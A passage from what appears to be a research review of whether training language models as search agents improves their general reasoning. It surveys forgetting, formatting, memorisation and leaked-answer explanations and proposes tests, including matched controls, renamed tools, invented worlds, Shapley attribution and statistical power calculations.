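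Some reports of better reasoning after search training refer only to reasoning about search. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) reports that small models learned "reasoning ability" from a larger search agent, and describes this ability as planning the next move and using retrieved information. When the researchers fed the models false summaries, the trained students' scores fell by 4.8 points, compared with 15.3 for the untrained model. This result doesn't show whether the training improved closed-book mathematics. The AllSpark Team's positive claim for Iris also concerns agent tasks.

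Gains from reasoning training don't automatically transfer to agent tasks either. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model trained on hard reasoning problems without tool-use data. After both models received the same introductory agent training, it did substantially worse than a Qwen model on most agent benchmarks. Adding agent data to pretraining closed much of the gap.

### What might cause the loss

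**Forgetting.** Training on one task changes weights that other tasks also use. Huan and colleagues measured how far their models had moved from the base model and found that RL changed next-word probabilities much less than SFT did, which fits RL's smaller drop in performance on other tasks. They also measured how far the models' internal activations moved, but this evidence is weaker. On tasks that need little reasoning, activations moved about as far under RL (36.9 on their scale) as under SFT (38.2), yet the RL model scored 40.7% on HaluEval and the SFT model 2.3%. The distance activations move therefore doesn't by itself predict how much performance a model loses.

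An agent can keep earlier skills through further RL. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent in WebShop and then in TextCraft, its WebShop score went from 86.5 to 86.3. The results were less favorable in the Llama experiments, where the SFT stage helped preserve performance during later RL in the environments it covered, but made performance in Sokoban, which it did not cover, more likely to decline. After RL in WebShop, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in the model with the SFT stage and barely changed in the one without it.

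RL often teaches agents to reason more briefly and finish sooner. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, Xi and colleagues' smaller agent used 161 tokens per attempt, down from 625. Shorter reasoning is efficient on a simple grid, but it could hurt the agent's performance on a mathematics exam.

Liu, Guan and colleagues tested the extreme case by switching off step-by-step reasoning. An agent trained this way in ALFWorld improved there by 51 points but scored 1.0% in WebShop, where the agent that reasoned scored 30.5%. An agent can therefore master one environment without written reasoning yet need it to cope with another. This makes shorter reasoning a plausible cause of Tencent's losses, but Tencent's tables don't give answer lengths, so we can't tell from them whether the agent wrote less on AIME after search training.

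**Over-use of tools.** The Yuanbao team suggest that heavy search training may bias a model towards using tools, so that it might keep trying to search even in a closed-book exam. The BabyAI agent's dependence on a list of actions shows that RL can create this kind of reliance. But none of these experiments measured unnecessary tool calls on mathematics or science questions. Xi and colleagues found the opposite fault in SearchQA, where guessing or making up facts accounted for 24% of the trained agent's failures.

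A model may be able to solve a problem but fail to give its answer in the form a test requires. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) separated these two abilities on a test of calling software functions over several turns. One set of training examples showed a 4-billion-parameter model how to solve the tasks, but in other harnesses. Another set told the model what to do, so it only practiced using the test's harness. The model scored 8.5% after training on the first set, 32.5% after the second, and 58.8% after both.

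Lee and colleagues also found that SFT in one harness could make performance collapse in another, even as the model's knowledge of the tasks improved. RL did not cause this. The SFT model's 2.3% on HaluEval may be such a collapse. Formatting problems are less likely to explain Tencent's losses, because those are much smaller and came from RL. Reading the failed answers would be an easy way to check.

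## Tests that would separate strategy from memorisation

A higher score on a reasoning benchmark is consistent with any of the explanations considered so far. To distinguish between them, researchers have to change a factor that one explanation depends on and another does not, then check whether the gain remains. The table lists what each explanation predicts about a search-trained model's gain over its base model on the same test.

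| Test | Learned strategy | Memorised pattern | Recalled answer | Leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, with and without tools | Some gain without tools | Gain only with tools | Gain without tools, on factual questions | Gain only with web access |
| HLE sorted by what each question requires | Gain on derivations too | Gain on look-up questions only | Gain on widely published facts | Gain wherever a copy is online |
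| Renamed tools, reordered clues, new wording | Gain survives | Gain shrinks | Gain survives new tool names, may shrink with new wording | Gain shrinks if the wording no longer matches the copy |
| Invented world, or very recent facts | Gain survives | Gain survives only for familiar kinds of question | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Fixed document collection | Gain survives | Gain survives | Gain survives | Gain disappears |
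| Supporting documents removed | Gain mostly disappears | Gain mostly disappears | Some gain survives | Gain disappears |
| Second copy trained on the same teacher without search | Search-trained copy leads closed-book | No closed-book lead | Little or no lead | No closed-book lead |
| Scores at successive checkpoints | Reasoning and search scores rise together | Reasoning stays flat while search improves | Scores rise on old facts only | Score follows the number of pages opened |

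No single row separates all four explanations. For example, a fixed document collection can remove leaked answers, but it doesn't address the other three explanations. Several explanations can also be partly true, so ruling out one will often shrink a gain without eliminating it.

### Sorting HLE by what each question requires

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) classifies a benchmark as knowledge-centric if most items mainly require finding or verifying a fact, and as reasoning-centric if most require inference, calculation, comparison or tracking a changing state. Reviewers could apply the same rule to each HLE question, with a third group for questions that need both, such as the one about Hebrew syllables.

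Researchers have to label the questions before they see any scores. If they label a question "look-up" because search helped a model answer it, the finding that search helps on look-up questions is true by definition.

Sorting the questions by subject would be quicker but unreliable, as the hummingbird question filed under mathematics shows. Tang and colleagues count 45% of the text-only questions as mathematics. Researchers also disagree about how much the exam as a whole depends on retrieval. *Beyond Confidence* describes it as a benchmark where "retrieval plays a minor role", while WebSailor-V2's developers treat their HLE score as evidence of the value of retrieval.

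Even experts find the questions difficult to sort. After removing the factual-recall questions, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* used nine of the remaining 99 to check whether reviewers agreed, and dropped another 11 while labelling the rest. One question about metal fatigue depends on assuming a maximum of 10 million load cycles, although 1 million is an equally standard choice.

Such errors are common across the exam. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions, accepted only 668 as released, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Correcting questions with a faulty problem or answer raised models' accuracy on them by 30 to 40 percentage points.

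Using only the certified questions would reduce this noise but could bias the split. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in fields where experts can check an answer objectively, such as mathematics and chemistry, and put doubtful questions from other fields in the uncertain group. Those other fields probably contain many of the look-up questions.

Researchers can also separate the two skills by giving models different amounts of help with the same question. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) uses four conditions: the question alone, with the concepts needed to solve it, with relevant documents, and with those documents mixed among distracting ones. If search training raises the score only in the last condition, the model has become better at ignoring irrelevant text. If it also raises the score when the concepts are supplied, the model has become better at combining them.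 However, a well-chosen list of concepts may reveal how to solve the question.

### Changing the surface

Renaming tools is one of the easiest surface changes to make. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced action names in 16 simulated environments with synonyms or meaningless symbols, but kept the tasks, the effect of each action and its written description the same. An agent that reads the descriptions should be able to perform as well as before.

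Some agents couldn't adapt when the commands in their environment were renamed. AgentLM-14B, fine-tuned on a stronger model's trajectories, scored 61.2 in the WebShop shopping environment with the original command names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. In another example, an agent kept writing "click" after the shop's response listed "find" and "press" as the only valid commands.

A drop in the trained model's score isn't enough to diagnose memorisation, because new names may make the task harder for any model. GPT-5 mini, which Gu and colleagues did not fine-tune, fell from 36.2 to 1.25 in the same shop when the names were symbols. It is better to calculate the gain from training separately for each set of names. Their scores for Qwen3-8B before and after fine-tuning give these gains:

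| Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +75.7 | +67.1 | +70.1 |
| SciWorld | +26.1 | +11.8 | +8.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.0 | −10.5 | −14.5 |

After the action names changed, the fine-tuned model kept almost all of its gain in WebShop but less than half of its gain in SciWorld. In ALFWorld, it did worse than the original model. The same model therefore learned something fairly general in WebShop, but what it learned in ALFWorld was tied to the action names.

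Gu and colleagues also listed the old and new names side by side and counted which one each agent used. In ALFWorld, where renaming had lowered its score by only 10 points, AgentLM-70B used the old names about ten times as often as the new ones. In WebShop, where renaming had lowered its score by 49 points, it used both about equally. The two measures would lead to opposite conclusions about where the agent depends most on familiar names, so neither is reliable on its own.

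A failure with renamed tools may also be a formatting error. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) renames the household action "Go" to "NavigateTo". An agent that writes the old name gets the reply "Invalid tool format", even if going there was the right decision.

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) reran the tests in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, executing misnamed tool calls whenever the intended action was clear instead of rejecting them. Any success recovered this way came from a model that had chosen the right action but written it wrongly. Older models, including several from the Qwen3 family, recovered the most when all the tools in a subject area had been merged into one, because they kept using the original tools' names. The newer Qwen3.5 models made almost no such errors.

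Passing a renaming test proves little, because renaming is a mild change for most models. Merging tools lowered the nine open models' scores by a median of 19 points, and making one action depend on several calls usually lowered them more. Developers can also train for the test. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) pairs every training interface with an altered copy, which makes agents robust to renamed actions without necessarily improving their reasoning. Liu, Tan and colleagues found that such training fixed failures on the kinds of change it included and closely related ones, but not on new kinds.

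The training method matters too. In examples from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a model trained by SFT tended to call the old tools after the tools changed, while one trained by RL sometimes switched to the new ones.

Changing the question is a better test of reasoning than changing the tools. Testers could reorder the clues, ask for a count instead of a name, or add a clue that contradicts the others. An agent that always starts by searching for the most distinctive clue might still succeed when the clues are reordered but fail when one contradicts the rest.

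*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested how rewording 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, affected models' accuracy. GPT-4o paraphrased each question, then wrote another version that described the key people or things instead of naming them. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% with the paraphrases and to 54.5% with the indirect descriptions.

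They interpret the fall as a sign that models rely on familiar wording, but the evidence is weak. Indirect descriptions lower scores by 7.0 points when averaged by model and 11.5 when averaged by subject, because the two tables have different starting scores. GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on its own paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 29% on the original questions, barely above guessing if there are four options, so the grader may have misread its answers. A rewritten question may also be ambiguous or easier than the original.

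Rewording questions indirectly would be a particularly poor test for search agents, because their training questions consist largely of vague descriptions. A search-trained model might do well on the reworded questions just because it has practised decoding such descriptions.

Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes to a test before scoring anything, making sure they preserve the skill being tested, and reporting scores on both the original and changed versions with their uncertainty. A tester who chooses the changes after seeing scores could try ten rewordings and publish only the one that gives the desired result.

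### Invented worlds and fixed collections

An invented world prevents a model from using facts it learned in pretraining. In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built one with about 3,600 fictional people, places and organisations. They first generated a network of facts, then had a language model write a web page for each entity. To make sure an agent could follow the links, they wrote 15 search queries for each and kept a link only if at least five queries found the right page.

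The network produced more than 41,000 questions, of which they kept 642 for testing. Simple questions follow one chain of facts. Complex ones combine two chains, for example by asking which of two people is older, or use the answer to one question as part of the next. Agents searched the invented pages during the test:

| Model | Simple questions (%) | Complex questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 17.6 | 3.3 |
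| Qwen3-8B, trained in SearchGym | 75.0 | 40.6 |
| ASearcher-Web-QwQ, trained on other data | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.4 | 47.6 |

The untrained model could not have learned these facts in pretraining, so the large gain shows that training improved its ability to find and combine them. But the test questions come from the same generator as the training questions, so a memorised pattern would work on both. They also concern the same 3,600 pages, so the trained agent may have learned some of the facts while practising other questions.

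Testing the agent on a second invented world, unused in training, would remove the possibility that it had memorised the answers. Testers could also ask the trained agent the original questions without letting it search. If it can still name a fictional person's birthplace, it must have memorised or guessed it.

Before training, Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 23.5% on the simple questions, higher than the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model should be at least as capable, so its low score may partly reflect trouble using the tools, and some of its gain from training may come from fixing this.

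A fixed collection of real documents keeps the facts realistic and gives every model the same pages. To build BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 look for evidence for each BrowseComp question, and 14 students then spent more than 400 hours checking that evidence. The team kept 830 of the 1,266 questions. They made the search harder by splitting each question into about seven simpler queries and adding pages that an ordinary web search returned for those queries.

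Such a collection can be easier to search than the web. Each question has on average about six supporting documents and 76 misleading ones in a collection of only 100,195. The selection also favours questions whose evidence o3 or the students could find. Agents in the original tests saw only the beginning of each document, which left out the answer for 13.5% of questions.

*CORE* describes a harder version that uses 553 million web documents, collected without reference to the benchmark. Its developers kept a question only if they could verify every step of its solution in those documents. This design reduces the artificial concentration of relevant pages but doesn't prevent an agent from answering from memory.

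A test can also be too hard for a small model. In *CAFE* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.4% on BrowseComp-Plus before training, 5.3% after SFT and 6.8% after ordinary RL. The paper's own RL method reached 7.7%, which means it answered only seven or eight more questions correctly than ordinary RL. A model that fails nine questions in ten could improve its reasoning considerably without scoring higher.

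### What a closed-book gain can hide

Removing search eliminates leaked answers and most benefits of a search routine, but a closed-book gain can still have other causes, such as the way the model writes its answers. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied models trained by RL on mathematics and tested on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. In one example, the base model wrote that the correct answer was B, and the trained model put B in a formatted answer box. Both were right, but a grading program that checked only the box marked the base model wrong.

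Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, grading programs copied from public code measured an average gain of 22.5 points. When Lyu graded the same outputs with a program that accepted an answer in either place, the gain fell to 4.0 points. Formatting therefore accounted for 82% of the gain, or 77% according to language models that read the answers independently. On one 32-billion-parameter pair, formatting accounted for almost none of the gain.

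Researchers can check for this by regrading stored outputs, without any new training. They should do so before drawing conclusions from any closed-book comparison, including one that shows a loss.

Better recall could also cause the gains. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that written reasoning helps models remember simple facts, even when the question can't usefully be split into steps. In one of its test sets, 903 of 1,000 questions require only one fact. If search training makes a model reason for longer before answering, its GPQA Diamond score could rise because it remembers more chemistry. Testing with problems that state every fact they require would avoid this effect.

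Reasoning copied from the teacher is the hardest cause to rule out. To measure its effect, researchers can train a matched control, a second copy of the base model, on the same teacher's reasoning without any searching.

For each question in the search training set, researchers would give the teacher the pages it opened during its original search and have it reason to the answer without tools. One copy of the student, the control, would learn from this reasoning, while the other would learn from the original search trajectories. Both copies should train with the same learning rate, number of updates and number of tokens, counting only text that the student learns to write and not the web pages. If RL follows, the control should practise the same questions with the pages supplied.

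When neither copy has tools, their scores divide the gain into two parts:

$$T_{\text{search}} - B = (T_{\text{control}} - B) + (T_{\text{search}} - T_{\text{control}})$$

Here $B$ is the base model's closed-book score. The difference between the control and the base model measures the contribution of the teacher's reasoning, and the difference between the two trained copies measures what learning to search added.

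This control also has weaknesses. A teacher that receives the right pages has fewer dead ends to abandon, so its reasoning may contain fewer examples of backtracking. If the search copy then does better, the reason could be that searching taught it to recover from failure or that the control received a poorer selection of the teacher's reasoning. The training data may also differ in variety even when the token totals match. Search trajectories are long, so the control may need extra questions to reach the same total, and those questions could improve its reasoning.

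### Which part of the agent improved

*CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) locates an agent's gain by splitting each attempt between the RL-trained model and the model from before RL. It divides the work into four roles: writing the reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the query, and writing the final answer. Either model can fill each role, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations.

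For example, the old model might write a thought, and the new model might then decide to search. The old model writes the query, the search engine returns passages, and the new model writes the final answer. Each model continues from the full record, including what the other wrote. The researchers ran all 16 combinations on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), which mostly need one fact, and 1,000 from HotpotQA. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

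The benefit of replacing one role depends on which others are already new. The researchers therefore use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. There are 24 orders in which one could replace the four roles, and a role's value is its average contribution over all of them:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{24} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(S_i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i) \right]$$

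Here $S_i$ is the set of roles already replaced before role $i$, and $v$ is the score of a combination. The four values add up to the total gain. These are some of the results, with each role's share as a percentage of the gain:

| Agent and questions | Score before and after RL (%) | Reasoning | Decision | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base, NQ | 15.8 → 45.2 | 70 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
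| Qwen2.5-7B base, NQ | 25.5 → 48.2 | 40 | 9 | 13 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, HotpotQA | 18.3 → 44.1 | 45 | 18 | 5 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base, NQ | 2.1 → 17.2 | 27 | 26 | 0 | 47 |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct, NQ | 12.7 → 28.8 | −23 | 41 | 16 | 66 |

Better queries contributed little to the gains. Chandradevan and colleagues put the contribution at no more than 15%, although their own results reach 16%. In a further test, they gave the old models the passages the new ones had found, which added at most 3 points. Letting the new model write the reasoning added 11 to 22 points.

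That is weaker evidence for transfer than it sounds, because "reasoning" here includes planning, reading the passages and some formatting. The answer role is even more ambiguous. For Qwen2.5-7B on NQ, its share fell from 38% to −5% under more lenient scoring, so on those questions the new model had mainly learned to write answers in the expected form. The base version of Llama-3.2-1B gained 15 points even though it stopped searching, and its share of properly formatted answers rose from 40% to 100%.

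The agents also did not learn when they had enough evidence to stop. Two of the trained models scored within one point of their original results when they were forced to make a fixed number of searches, chosen to suit the dataset, instead of deciding for themselves when to stop.

Shares can mislead when roles depend on each other. For Llama-3.2-3B on NQ, replacing only the reasoning raised the score by 0.1 points and replacing only the decision lowered it by 2.5, but replacing both raised it by 6.4. Each model also has to continue text it would not have written itself, which may make some combinations look worse than they should.

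All of these scores come from questions answered by searching, so a natural next test would be to run the same combinations on HLE's derivation questions. If scores there rose when the new model did the reasoning and the old model did everything else, and formatting didn't explain the gain, the case for transfer would be much stronger.

### Following scores through training

Researchers can also save the model at regular intervals during training and test every version on both search and reasoning. If reasoning improves in the first 50 steps and then stays flat while search keeps improving, the model has probably learned an answer format or made some other quick adjustment. If reasoning rises steadily with search, transfer is more plausible. The cross-environment experiments suggest that reasoning could also get worse while search improves.

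Gu and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B through eight passes over a set of agent trajectories. On database tasks, the score with the original action names rose early in training while the score with changed names fell. Later, the score with changed names recovered and the gap narrowed. The recovery was weaker on operating-system tasks. Someone who tested only an early version would have concluded that the model had only memorised names from its database training.

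Two scores can rise together without being connected. Longer written reasoning could improve both, and almost any two quantities that increase during training will be correlated over time. Testing the matched control at the same checkpoints would help, because any rise that appears in both copies can't be due to searching.

Choosing the best checkpoint after seeing the test scores can also exaggerate gains. Zhang and colleagues report results from their best-performing checkpoint, which is common practice. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 0.9 points, the highest score would exceed their true level by about 1.4 points on average. Researchers should choose the checkpoint using a separate set of questions.

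### How many questions a test needs

At 20% accuracy on 2,154 questions, roughly the size of HLE's text-only set, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{2154}} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, the gain would need to be about 2.8 times as large, or 3.4 points.

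Comparing the two models question by question can do better, because both face the same easy and hard questions. Suppose the trained model solves 143 questions that the base model misses, and misses 100 that the base model solves. Its net gain is 43 questions, or 2.0 points. The standard error then depends mainly on the 243 questions where the models disagree:

$$\frac{\sqrt{143 + 100 - 43^2/2154}}{2154} \approx 0.007$$

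This is 0.7 points, so the same 2-point gain is now nearly three standard errors from zero.

Splitting the exam makes the estimates less precise. With 650 look-up questions and 1,100 derivations, the standard errors of the two gains at 20% accuracy would be about 2.2 and 1.7 points. The difference between the gains would have a standard error of 2.8 points, so it would have to be about 8 points to be easy to detect without comparing results question by question.

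Repeated runs are necessary because agents behave differently each time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), ten runs of one software agent under identical settings scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. The scores still varied when the agent was set to always choose the most likely next word. Training results vary too, so researchers need to train more than one copy of each model before they can attribute a small difference in scores to the training method.

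### One protocol from start to finish

Suppose a research group wants to know whether search training improves the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter model. Every number in this example is invented.

Before training, the group writes down that its main comparison will be between the closed-book scores of the search-trained copy and the matched control on 2,000 new problems in mathematics, logic and physics. The group wrote these problems after the base model's pretraining ended, and each includes every fact needed to solve it. Two reviewers sort HLE's text-only questions into 650 look-ups, 1,100 derivations and 408 that need both. The group also builds an invented world with 2,000 questions, of which 1,000 are about hidden entities and resemble the training data, and 1,000 take unfamiliar forms, such as counting items or finding a contradiction.

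The group then trains the search copy on 10,000 of a teacher's search trajectories, followed by RL on search questions. The control learns from the same teacher without searching, then goes through RL with the pages supplied. The group trains three copies of each with different random seeds.

All models take the tests in the same harness, with the same limits and a grader that recognises answers in any clear form. For HLE, the agents search a fixed collection from which the group has removed copies of the exam. The group also tests all the models with and without tools, and reads a sample of failures. The average scores are:

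| Test | Base (%) | Control (%) | Search-trained (%) | Lead over control (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New problems, closed-book | 40.0 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 0.5 (1.6) |
| HLE derivations, with search | 8.0 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 0.3 (1.3) |
| HLE look-ups, with search | 14.0 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 (2.2) |
| Invented world, familiar questions | 20.0 | 27.0 | 62.0 | 35.0 (2.1) |
| Invented world, unfamiliar questions | 15.0 | 21.0 | 33.0 | 12.0 (2.0) |
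| The same, with renamed tools | 15.0 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 8.0 (1.9) |

The search-trained model gained 4.5 points over its base on the closed-book problems, but the control gained 4.0 points without learning to search. Most of the improvement therefore came from the teacher's reasoning or from practising the questions. The remaining half point is well within the margin of error. The test could still have missed a real benefit of 2 or 3 points, so the group can't conclude that learning to search contributed nothing.

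The gain on HLE comes almost entirely from look-ups. The search-trained model would score about 2.6 points higher than the control on the whole exam even if it hadn't improved on the mixed questions. Recall and leaks can't explain all of its improvement at searching, because it also leads in the invented world. Its lead is much smaller on unfamiliar questions, so part of what it learned is probably a memorised pattern. When the group executes misnamed tool calls anyway, the 29.0% in the last row rises to 33.0%, so the loss from renaming was a formatting problem.

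The control had no training with tools, so its scores in the lower five rows may understate how well it reasons. Only the closed-book row is a fair comparison of the two copies' reasoning.

Different results would have favoured other explanations. If the search-trained model had scored 50% closed-book, 6 points above the control, and had also improved on HLE's derivations, that would have been good evidence that it had learned a strategy. A closed-book score of 37%, below the base model, would have indicated that specialising in search had weakened its other abilities. If it had led on familiar questions in the invented world but not on unfamiliar ones, that would have suggested it had memorised a pattern.

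If the model had improved on HLE's look-ups but not in the invented world, recalled or leaked answers would be the most likely explanations. The group could then compare the live web with the fixed collection. A gain only on the live web would suggest leaks, but the web also offers more legitimate evidence, so the group would have to read the pages the agent opened. A gain that remained in the fixed collection, especially after the group removed the supporting documents, would suggest recall.

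The group should also repeat the closed-book comparison with a base model from another family, since a lead found only in Qwen might depend on Qwen's earlier training.
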